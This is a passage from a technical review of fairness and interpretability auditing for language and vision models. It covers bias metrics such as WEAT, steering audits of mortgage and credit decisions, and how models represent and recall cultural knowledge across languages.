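Small groups are the most likely source of error because they make total variation look larger than it is. The smallest group in HAM10000 had 60 images. An auditor who ranks attributes by raw separation, without comparing it with the separation under shuffled labels, may be ranking them partly by how small their groups are.

The experiments also simplify the decision a developer faces. Every task had two possible answers and every attribute had two groups, such as White and non-White patients. A model could be insensitive to that division and still need more data from one of the many groups within "non-White". The total amount of training data was also fixed, so more data from one group meant less from the other, whereas developers who collect new data usually add to what they have. Alloula and colleagues warn that a finding of low separation could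 become an excuse for not investing in data from marginalised groups.

### Forecasting which questions a language model will get wrong

For language models, the untested cases are often new combinations of things the model handles well separately. A model may name the capital of Spain correctly in English and write fluent Japanese, yet fail when asked for the capital in Japanese. Finding these failures by translating every question into every language would be expensive. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict them from the English question and ordinary text in the other language.

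The researchers represent the fact by the model's vector for the English question, and the language by a set of directions along which the vectors for ordinary text in that language vary most. If the fact and the language lie in similar directions, the model may confuse them when it has to handle both. For each direction, including the fact's, the researchers add up the absolute cosines with all the others and divide by the total number of directions. The highest result is the interference score. For example, if the fact's vector has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two perpendicular language directions, the result for the fact is (0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.3. The results for the language directions are 0.2 and 0.1, so the interference score is 0.3.

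On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, higher scores were associated with more wrong answers in every language tested. The method also worked on two larger models, except for Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese as well as English, may store facts directly in Chinese without needing to combine the two parts.

The score ranks questions within one language, so it can help a developer decide which Japanese questions to test first. It doesn't show whether the model will do worse in Japanese than in Spanish. The forecasts also require some initial test results, because the researchers used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to read.

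Lu and colleagues did not alter the vectors to test whether interference causes the errors, but predicting failures may not require such a test. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that certain attention patterns predicted how language models would handle unfamiliar sentences, even though causal tests suggested that the same patterns worked against that behaviour. However, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a causal role in a model's answers predicted whether it would be right on unfamiliar data better than other features did. A developer can use a marker without such a role to decide where to test, but changing it may not prevent the failure.

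## Language models: bias scores and fair answers with unequal internals

Using a marker to decide where to test a model is reasonable only if someone has checked that the marker predicts failures. For several years, researchers judged language systems by bias scores computed from word vectors without checking whether those scores predicted bias in applications. When others checked, they found that the scores mostly did not. Newer models pose the opposite problem, since they can give two groups equal answers while representing them differently.

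### The Word Embedding Association Test

Early language systems gave each word one fixed vector, called a word embedding, and words used in similar contexts got similar vectors. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people link concepts such as "woman" and "family", to these vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as occupations, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female pronouns. It measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

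In this invented example, a word's association is its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words.

| Target word | Cosine with "he" and "him" | Cosine with "she" and "her" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Carpenter | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Secretary | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Nurse | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The usual score is an effect size:

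effect size = (average association of the first set − average association of the second set) / standard deviation across all target words

The averages are 0.15 and −0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so the effect size is 0.30 / 0.158, or 1.9, out of a maximum of 2. The score reflects how consistently the two sets of occupations differ, rather than how much. If every association in the table were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink tenfold too and the score would still be 1.9, although an application might then treat "he" and "she" almost identically.

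### Why the scores lost their standing

Researchers call a bias score like WEAT intrinsic because it is computed from the word vectors alone, and they call a performance gap in an application extrinsic. Work on "debiasing" word vectors assumed that lowering intrinsic bias would also lower extrinsic bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but they knew of no research that confirmed this assumption.

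They tested the assumption by deliberately making word vectors more or less biased. One method removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, and another moved the vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart. They then built two kinds of application on each set of vectors. The first works out which person a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs in which, for example, "he" refers to a physician in one sentence and "she" does in the other. The second detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

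Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores had a moderately high correlation with the applications' bias in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) extended the question to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. In these models, a word's vector depends on the words around it. The paper compared two intrinsic bias scores with four measures of bias in toxicity detection and generated text, for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

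Some of the disagreement may come from the extrinsic measures. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes generated text more varied, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. The researchers also summarized each model by how much a score varied across groups, without recording which group came out worst. Even a high correlation would therefore not show that two measures identify the same group as disadvantaged.

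### Measuring the same bias on both sides

These findings may reflect the fact that the two kinds of score measured different biases. Cao and colleagues' intrinsic score measured how groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the applications concerned toxic language. When the researchers replaced the word lists with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words, eight of nine correlations rose and the other stayed the same.

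| Bias in the application | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Many of the new correlations were still not statistically significant. The last row uses only 12 models because the others were unsuited to generating text.

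Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, returned to fixed word vectors, which take so little compute to train that many versions can be made. They point out that one standard WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias concerns occupations. They instead took their word lists from each application's test data and created 45 versions of the vectors with different amounts of bias.

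| Word lists used for WEAT | Correlation with bias in resolving pronouns | Correlation with gender bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists taken from the application's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the lists produced a strong correlation for pronouns, where there had been none, but made little difference for hate speech. It also didn't help with racial bias in hate speech detection, where correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.24. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias resembles WEAT because both depend on links between particular words, such as "physician" and "he". Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than whether it contains a hateful word.

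Even the strong correlation is limited evidence, because the researchers used expanded versions of the same lists to bias the vectors. The new lists therefore changed both the measurement and the vectors being measured. The correlation shows that deliberately changing how the vectors relate occupations to pronouns affects an application that links the two. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered vectors. A WEAT score of zero didn't guarantee fairness either, since the pronoun system still performed about ten points better on stereotypical sentences at that score.

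Later research supports the idea that the choice of measure matters. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Orgad and colleagues in which another internal measure tracked the effects of debiasing better than WEAT did. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the same metric for a pretrained model and for prompted tasks, and reports that bias can carry over from the model to those tasks. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the bias signal is much weaker in realistic text than in artificial test sentences. Its bias probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on artificial sentence pairs but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

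### Associations and decisions in current models

Developers of the most capable models don't release their models' vectors, so outsiders have to look for associations in the models' answers. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses carefully chosen prompts as a substitute for access to the representations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used this approach to test whether associations predict decisions in eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

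The test used Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. To measure association, Abdullah X asked each model to divide 100 points between possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities, for a person with a given surname. To measure decisions, Abdullah X had the models score 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with the same qualifications under different surnames.

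Gemini scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common surnames for high-status backgrounds, the largest difference among the eight models; the smallest was six points. Elite surnames also scored higher than equally unusual surnames without an elite association, so rarity doesn't explain the result. Yet in five models, including Gemini, the decision scores for elite and common surnames were within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other, a margin Abdullah X had set in advance. The estimates for the other three models were imprecise or close to that margin, and showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

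Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20. This is weak evidence about whether the two are related, because a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.8 and there was hardly any favouritism to predict. Gemini's result, a very strong association with almost no effect on decisions, is more informative. But it may not hold for vaguer tasks, because every candidate came with four kinds of relevant evidence, which left little to guess.

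When a model does have to guess, its answer can contradict its representation. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When a worker's gender was unclear, several models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female but answered "male" when forced to choose. The reverse, a male representation with a female answer, never occurred. An auditor who examined only the representations would have predicted the wrong bias for these jobs.

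Changing a model's associations can still be useful. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, intervened instead of looking for correlations. They trained three open models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then used the altered models for predictions about credit, employment and income, without further fairness training. Decisions became fairer in most settings, with no significant loss of accuracy. As with the distorted X-rays described earlier, the training may also have changed other things that made the decisions fairer. The result gives developers a reason to try such training, but an auditor would still have to measure the decisions.

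### Equal approvals and unequal representations

The most detailed study of equal answers with unequal internals is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). The researchers created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, and differed only in the applicant's name. One name was typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans, with 15 names for each group. The researchers gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 48 layers, and allowed it only to approve or deny each one.

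The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It decided differently on only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. By the usual formula for paired data, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 percentage points, so the test rules out a gap much larger than 0.7 points for applications like these. The model's confidence, measured as the difference between its scores for the two answers, was also nearly the same for both groups. Approvals rose with credit scores, which shows the model used relevant information.

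Next, Tripathy and Buckmann compared the representations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the vector for the White name from the vector for the Black name in every pair, and averaged the results:

difference vector = average over pairs of (vector with Black name − vector with White name)

The length of this difference vector rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it at the end. Two other open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the groups equally while the internal difference between the groups grew across the layers.

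However, the vectors also grow as each layer adds to them. In Gemma, the difference was about 1% of the size of a typical vector at layer 24, where it started to grow, and still about 1% at layer 46, where it peaked. Most of its growth between those layers therefore seems to come from the growth of the vectors. The fall in the last layer may also come from a change in vector size, because Gemma rescales every vector just before it scores the possible next words.

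### Steering the mortgage decisions

To find out whether the model uses this difference, Tripathy and Buckmann steered it by adding or subtracting the difference vector, multiplied by a strength of 5 to 40. They tested 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, the model had approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. Steering the 32 approved applications with White names towards the Black names, at a strength of 40 between layers 18 and 24, turned nearly all of them into denials. The same steering had little effect in early or late layers.

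The researchers call the effect asymmetric because the other three combinations changed few decisions. But two of the three should change few decisions even if the effect is symmetric, meaning that moving towards the Black names always lowers an application's score and moving towards the White names always raises it by the same amount.

| Original application | Moved towards | Expected if the effect is symmetric | Result in Gemma |
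|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Denials | Nearly all denied |
| Black name, approved | White names | No change | Few changes |
| White name, denied | Black names | No change | Few changes |
| Black name, denied | White names | Approvals | Few changes |

Only the last row is evidence of asymmetry, but the denied applications may have been further from the cut-off than the approved ones, so that the same push was too small to reverse the decision. Comparing how far the scores moved, rather than how many decisions changed, would distinguish asymmetry from a difference in distance to the cut-off.

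In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black names, the reverse of the asymmetry in Gemma. In Llama, steering made the model incoherent before it produced reliable changes. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute this to Llama's smaller size and don't treat it as a sign of robustness.

They also asked whether the large differences in Gemma's late layers still carried information relevant to the decision. They took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where steering works. The vector from layer 46 turned every approval into a denial at a strength of only 10, so its direction evidently still affects decisions. It is unsurprising that it had a greater effect than layer 24's own vector, because it is much longer and so changes the activations much more at the same strength.

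### Placebo tests and sparse autoencoders

Any two names produce somewhat different vectors, so Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. These placebo differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions. The difference between Black and White names is therefore larger than ordinary variation between names.

The placebo result doesn't show that the direction itself matters, because the placebo vector may be shorter, and a shorter vector multiplied by the same strength changes the activations less. If the researchers paired names within a group at random, positive and negative differences would cancel out and the average would tend towards zero. A stricter test would use placebo and random vectors of the same length as the original, but the paper doesn't report one.

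It is also unclear what the difference vector represents. Names can suggest social class, age or region as well as race, and comparing the paired applications can't separate these. To investigate, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few learned features, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. They applied released autoencoders to four of Gemma's layers and looked for features that varied with the applicant's group after accounting for income, credit score and the other details.

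The features that varied most had no recognisable connection with race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. An audit that relied on finding a "race feature" would have missed a difference that could reverse decisions when used for steering. Without such a feature, the auditor also can't confirm that the steering changed the model's representation of race rather than something else.

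### What the steering result means for applicants

Changing a name from White to Black moves the representation, on average, by the difference vector. The 1,500 pairs are therefore a test of steering at a strength of 1, where the decisions were equal. At a strength of 40, the added vector is about 40% of the size of the representation, far larger than any shift from changing a name.

Both results can be true without any mechanism that suppresses bias. Suppose an approved application scores 4 points above the cut-off and a Black name lowers its score by 0.1. The decision stays the same, and a comparison of average scores might miss such a small effect. Multiplying the effect by 40 lowers the score by 4 points, enough to reach the cut-off. The experiment shows that Gemma can respond to this direction, but not that it treated any applicant unfairly.

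The Gemma result also does not show that training the model to be fair hid an earlier bias, because the version without instruction training approved every application and so offers no useful comparison. The study of ambiguous images compared models before and after such training and found that training had strengthened an unequal structure that already existed.

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that latent sensitivity matters even when current decisions are fair. An output test covers only the prompts the auditor tried, and a bank may later change its instructions, update the model or adapt it to a new product. If the model can still respond to group information, one of these changes could let that information affect decisions. Other research they review finds that biases can persist inside models that refuse to give biased answers. They therefore propose that regulators require suppliers to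 show both that outputs are equal and that adding group differences to the representations doesn't systematically change decisions.

The argument justifies steering as a stress test, but the result needs a baseline. Strong enough steering along many directions might reverse a decision, including directions unrelated to race. A useful requirement would limit the steering strength based on real inputs and compare the group direction with others of equal length. It would also need evidence that models with greater latent sensitivity more often become unfair after ordinary changes, which three models that began with equal outputs can't provide.

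Models should keep some sensitivity to group information. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US military draft, which has historically applied only to men, so a model that treats the sexes alike will get the facts wrong. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that suppressing concepts such as race can make a model worse at recognising bias. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should eliminate these representations.

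### Steering within the range of ordinary text

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, address the problem of excessive strength by scaling the push to the model's own range. Their audit has four technical steps:

1. Find a direction for the concept, such as gender. The researchers run the model on many gendered sentences and weight each one by how strongly the model itself links it to women or men.
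2. Scale the direction on separate sentences, so that strengths from −1 to 1 span the range of gender signals in ordinary text.
3. Remove explicit mentions of gender from the test cases. Then move each representation to a neutral point along the direction and add the scaled direction at 11 strengths between −1 and 1.
4. Fit a straight line to the model's outputs. Its slope is the sensitivity score, and a score near zero means that the concept hardly affects the decision.

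The audit covered invented court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. For admissions and medicine, steering and ordinary tests with altered inputs both found differences below one percentage point in most models. This is reassuring because it shows that the method does not find bias everywhere.

The results differed more for credit scoring. The researchers gave models the profiles of 1,000 loan applicants and measured the probability of a "bad credit" prediction. In the table, a negative score means the model rated women as better risks than men. For the last two columns, the researchers added first names to the profiles instead of stating the applicant's gender.

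| Model | Steering | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names given to one sex only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

For Llama, stating the applicant's gender made almost no difference, but steering suggested a substantial gap, and names given to only one sex then produced a gap of similar size. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the stated-gender test showed a gap in the opposite direction from steering, and the names agreed with steering. The mortgage study lacks this confirmation, because nobody found ordinary inputs that reproduced the effect of steering.

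The agreement has limits, though. For Llama, the gap fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points when the researchers added names given at least 90% of the time, but not always, to one sex. These suggest gender almost as clearly as names given to only one sex, so the larger gap may partly reflect something else about those names, such as how common they are. The scales also differ, because the steering score measures the change from the neutral point to one end of the range, while the other columns compare women with men directly.

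In credit scoring, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much each financial detail contributed to the variation in predictions. Steering changed the main contributions by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The smaller effect of steering supports the claim that the steering direction mostly represents gender.

The results for race are less convincing. In the court cases, the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had spoken. The researchers built the race direction from sentences in African American and mainstream White English. Steering towards the African American end raised conviction rates in all four models, by 2 to 20 points. But when the prompt stated the speaker's race, all four convicted Black speakers less often than White ones, by 6 to 15 points. The models may react differently to dialect and to a stated race, or the direction may include something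 else, such as informality.

A second race direction, built from different texts, again raised the conviction rates. Cyberey and colleagues take this as a sign that steering is more reliable than changing the prompt. But the score for Saul-7B, a legal model, fell from 20 points to 5, and two directions can give similar results while sharing the same flaw. In the other three models, neither changing the dialect nor stating the speaker's race reproduced the higher conviction rates for Black speakers, so the race result remains unconfirmed.

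### Whether bias stays in the same components

Two studies suggest that it is risky for an auditor who has found where a model is sensitive to reuse that finding on the model's next version. Both use an approximate form of activation patching, described earlier, to rank the connections between a model's components by their effect on a bias score. The copied signals come from an altered prompt in which, for example, a meaningless word replaces a nationality.

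In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-2. They found that a small share of connections accounted for most of the measured bias, but that which connections mattered depended on the wording. For nationality bias, the important connections for "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" overlapped very little. For gender bias, they overlapped much more across sentences. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality, also changed which connections mattered.

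Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, examined a different bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". They compared each model's list of the 300 most important connections before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, the list for positive statements about "us" kept 92% of its connections in GPT-2 Small and 2% in Llama-2. Fine-tuning intended to reduce the bias left 98% of the list unchanged in GPT-2 Small and none of it in Llama-3.

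These lists are poor evidence of whether a repair has worked, because a model can become less biased while its top-ranked connections stay nearly the same. The instability may also come partly from the ranking method, which estimates importance with a linear approximation. Connections with similar scores can easily change places. Prama and colleagues call for tests with more training seeds, which would show how much the lists change when the training data stay the same.

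Disabling the connections can reduce bias, but it can also make the model worse at language. In Llama-3, replacing the signals in the top 1% of connections reduced the bias score by 36%, compared with 10% for random connections, but badly damaged the model's general language ability. Chandna and colleagues found that the harm varied widely. In GPT-2 Small, a 36% reduction in nationality bias came with a 23% drop on a grammar test, while in Llama-2 a similar reduction on the other sentence came with almost no loss.

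A steering audit therefore applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions. After fine-tuning, the auditor should recompute the group direction, search again for the layers where it affects decisions, and rerun the paired applications, because the old layer may no longer be sensitive even if the new model is less fair.

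## Cultural and language groups

Culture is harder to label than sex or age, which hospital records usually state, so researchers mostly use countries as a substitute, and sometimes languages. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared language models' answers with national survey results and concluded that the nation may be too simple a unit. Language can be an even worse substitute. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models answered survey questions for 14 Arabic-speaking countries whose people differ in their views. The models gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 46.5% of the questions when prompted in English and on 66.5% when prompted in Arabic.

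Models also misjudge how many cultures share a norm. *ScopeBench* (2026) found that 21 leading models mostly applied norms too narrowly when they had to give a single answer, and too widely when they judged each culture separately.

Even when everyone agrees on the group, a wrong answer can have several causes. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is asked to name a popular family game in China. The answer "yutnori", a Korean board game, would suggest that the model confuses China with a neighbouring culture, while "Monopoly" would suggest that it defaults to a better-documented one. A model with no information about Chinese family games might also guess either answer.

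The model may instead have learned the correct answer but not give it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Across seven models, accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher with an English prompt that stated the user's country than with a local-language prompt that did not. For Bengali, one model's gap was 68 points.

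That comparison changes both the language and the context, so weaker performance in Bengali could explain part of the gap. But adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap. The models therefore had much of the knowledge but needed a cue to use it. More training data would help if the knowledge were missing, but it is an expensive way to fix failures that a cue can fix.

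### One question through the layers

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tried to find where inside a model such answers go wrong. They chose mythology because scholars have catalogued the same roles across many traditions, so each question has one accepted answer. For example, the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology is Ukko. They tested 18 open models on 27 roles in ten mythologies.

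They first gave each model a sentence that stated a god's name and role but not the culture, averaged the model's vectors over the name, and trained a linear probe to identify which of the ten cultures the god came from. At the best layer, the probes were right 79% of the time on average. A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time, so much of the probes' success may come from names that look Finnish or Japanese, for example.

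To find out when the name itself appears, the researchers used the logit lens, which decodes intermediate layers into words:

1. Give the model the question and record the vector after every layer.
2. Convert each of these vectors into token scores, as the model normally does only with the last one.
3. Check whether the first piece of "Ukko" is among the highest-scoring tokens.

In all 18 models, the right names began to reach the top only in the last 12% of layers, or from about layer 28 in a 32-layer model. Greek and Roman names reached the top first, and names from the other eight mythologies took about 1.3 layers longer on average in a 32-layer model. The lens can miss a name that is present in earlier layers, because the model was never trained to convert its intermediate vectors into words.

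The last internal test was activation patching, described earlier. The researchers copied the vector at one layer from, for example, the Greek version of a question into the model's processing of the Finnish version, and checked whether the model was now more likely to answer "Zeus" than "Ukko". The effect was small in the first third of the layers, grew through the middle, and peaked in the last quarter. The late peak is partly a result of the method, because a vector from the end of the network already contains the finished answer. The weak effect of early layers is more informative because it suggests that the model had not yet selected a name at that stage.

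### Recognising a name and producing it

Finally, the researchers had the models write the answer. They also tried a multiple-choice version that listed the figure with the same role from each of the ten mythologies, so that guessing would be right about 10% of the time, as with the probe.

| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model chooses the name from ten | Model writes the name |
|---|---|---|---|
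| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well but fail at decoding, the step that turns a representation into words. In every model, the most common outcome was a correct answer from the probe and a wrong written answer from the model.

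A simpler explanation is that the probe and the multiple-choice question both supply the name, while the open question requires the model to produce it. People who can't name the Finnish sky god may still recognise Ukko as Finnish. The probe's vectors also come from a different sentence, so they don't show that "Ukko" was present in the model while it worked on the question. To show that decoding fails, an auditor would have to find the right name in the vectors the model computes while producing a wrong answer.

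The wrong answers also look more like failures to recall the right name than substitutions of a famous one. They tended to be refusals, hedges or other figures from the right mythology. When a model failed all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. Confusion with a dominant culture is clearer in the multiple-choice test, where models chose the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors on Roman questions, compared with about 11% if errors were spread evenly.

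The probe score also does not predict which model will answer best. In the published figures for the 18 models, the correlation between probe accuracy and written-answer accuracy is about −0.17. Gemma-4-31B had one of the lowest probe scores but the most accurate written answers.

Changing the language of the question gives better evidence of knowledge that doesn't reach the output, because a model that names the Finnish god Ukko in Finnish but not in English must have the name stored. Models named Greek figures correctly 24 percentage points more often in English than in modern Greek, but they did 6 points better in Finnish than in English on Finnish figures and 7 points better in Chinese than in English on Chinese figures. The Finnish and Chinese differences are small, since rewording questions within English changed accuracy by about 4 points. Counting a name as known if the model produced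 it in either language raised the success rate by 8 points over the better single language. A comparison with extra English wordings indicated that this gain came from the second language and not just from the additional attempts.

### Cultures that overlap inside the model

Yu and colleagues used a method they call CultureScope to look for confusion between cultures. They also patch a vector from one prompt into another, but they use the second prompt to have the model describe the vector's content.

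1. The model answers a question, for example "Zakynthos" when asked for a popular holiday spot among Greeks.
2. At each layer, the researchers add up the vectors for the nouns and verbs in that answer.
3. They insert the sum into a new prompt that asks for related cultural knowledge, in place of a meaningless "x", and collect what the model writes.
4. They discard anything too far in meaning from the original question.

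Each country gets a list of concepts, weighted by how often they occur and how closely they relate to the questions. The cultural flattening score is the share of one country's total weight that falls on concepts also on another country's list, but not on every country's list. Suppose Algeria's list gives 0.4 to couscous, 0.3 to mint tea and 0.3 to football. If only football is on every country's list, and France's list includes mint tea but not couscous, the score from Algeria to France is 0.3, the weight of mint tea.

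On BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, the concepts of neighbouring countries tended to overlap in both directions. The concepts that turned up on other countries' lists were often those of Iran, the United States or China. Yu and colleagues suggest that models may represent less-documented cultures, such as those of Ethiopia and Algeria, through better-documented ones.

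The score alone isn't enough to establish this, because it doesn't correct for customs that neighbouring countries really share. A country with a long list of concepts also matches more of other countries' concepts, so the United States could score highly just because the model writes more about it.

In the researchers' multiple-choice test, each question included a wrong option from a country with a widely documented language. Three models chose that option 18% to 20% of the time and each of the other wrong options 16% to 18% of the time, a slight preference at most. On questions about countries with poorly documented languages, accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than average, but this preference hardly changed. The extra errors were spread over all the wrong options, as guesses would be. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' errors about these cultures come mainly from missing knowledge.

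Their results seem to conflict with the mythology study. One study finds cultures entangled inside the representation, while the other finds them distinct until the model writes its answer. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute the difference to what each study measures and to the questions, which concern everyday life in one study and a closed list of names in the other. They add that both problems could occur in the same model.

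Another likely reason is that the teams took their vectors from different places. CultureScope takes its vectors from an answer the model has already given. If a model wrongly answers "chess" for both Azerbaijan and Russia, the two lists will overlap even if the model represented the countries differently until the last layer. The mythology probe has the opposite bias because it takes its vectors from a correct name the researchers supplied. Neither result shows how distinctly the model represents two cultures while working out its answer.

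### Neurons that cultural answers depend on

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual neurons that cultural answers depend on. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes inside a layer. Setting each one to zero in turn would take millions of runs, so they estimated the effect from the gradient, the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes as the neuron's value changes:

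score = value of the neuron × gradient

If a neuron has a value of 2 and the probability rises by 0.03 for each unit, the score is 0.06. Switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about six percentage points. The method assumes the effect is linear, but it scores every neuron in one pass.

The researchers scored neurons on BLEnD questions about food, work and sport. They then subtracted each neuron's score when the model saw only the answer options, without the question, to remove neurons that only help with the format. They also removed neurons that respond to country names, using short passages in which the answer is a country mentioned in the text. Then they set the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, to zero and tested the models on other topics, such as education and family.

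| Model | Cultural questions | Cultural questions, random neurons off | Commonsense questions | Spotting paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66% → 36% | 65% | 82% → 75% | 80% → 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% → 38% | 64% | 80% → 75% | 78% → 79% |
| Phi-4 | 64% → 35% | 63% | 80% → 71% | 79% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 32% | 58% | 77% → 52% | 74% → 69% |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on the cultural questions by as much as 30 points. Guessing would give 25%, so the models lost most of their ability to answer these questions. Switching off the same number of random neurons did little damage, which shows that the models depend on the selected ones.

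It is less clear whether the neurons are specifically cultural. A model can identify a paraphrase from the input text alone, but it has to recall facts to answer cultural questions. Commonsense questions also require recall, and accuracy on them fell in all six models, by 25 points in Llama. Some commonsense questions have cultural content, which may explain part of the drop. Testing the altered models on facts from chemistry or geometry would show whether the neurons hold cultural knowledge or help with recall in general.

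The same method, with an additional filter, found neurons linked to single countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, followed by answers about Spain. But even the highest-scoring neuron for Iran helped on only 38% of the Iranian questions. An auditor who repairs a neuron linked to one country can therefore expect to affect related countries too, and to miss most of the questions about the intended one.

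Yamamoto and colleagues found most of these neurons in the early and middle layers. An earlier method, which selects neurons by how often they are active, had placed culture neurons in the upper layers. The team couldn't reproduce that result on Gemma-3-12B, and switching off the neurons the method selected hardly changed the scores. They suspect that such neurons respond to the wording typical of a culture's texts rather than to knowledge about the culture.

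The location of culture neurons can help in choosing which parts of a model to train. When the researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on a language task and updated only the parts with the most culture neurons, its cultural scores fell. The scores stayed almost unchanged when they updated parts with no culture neurons instead.

### Alignment with English

Languages are easier to audit than cultures because translators can write a sentence with the same meaning in each language. If a model represents a Swahili sentence and its English translation similarly, it may be able to apply what it learned from English text to Swahili.

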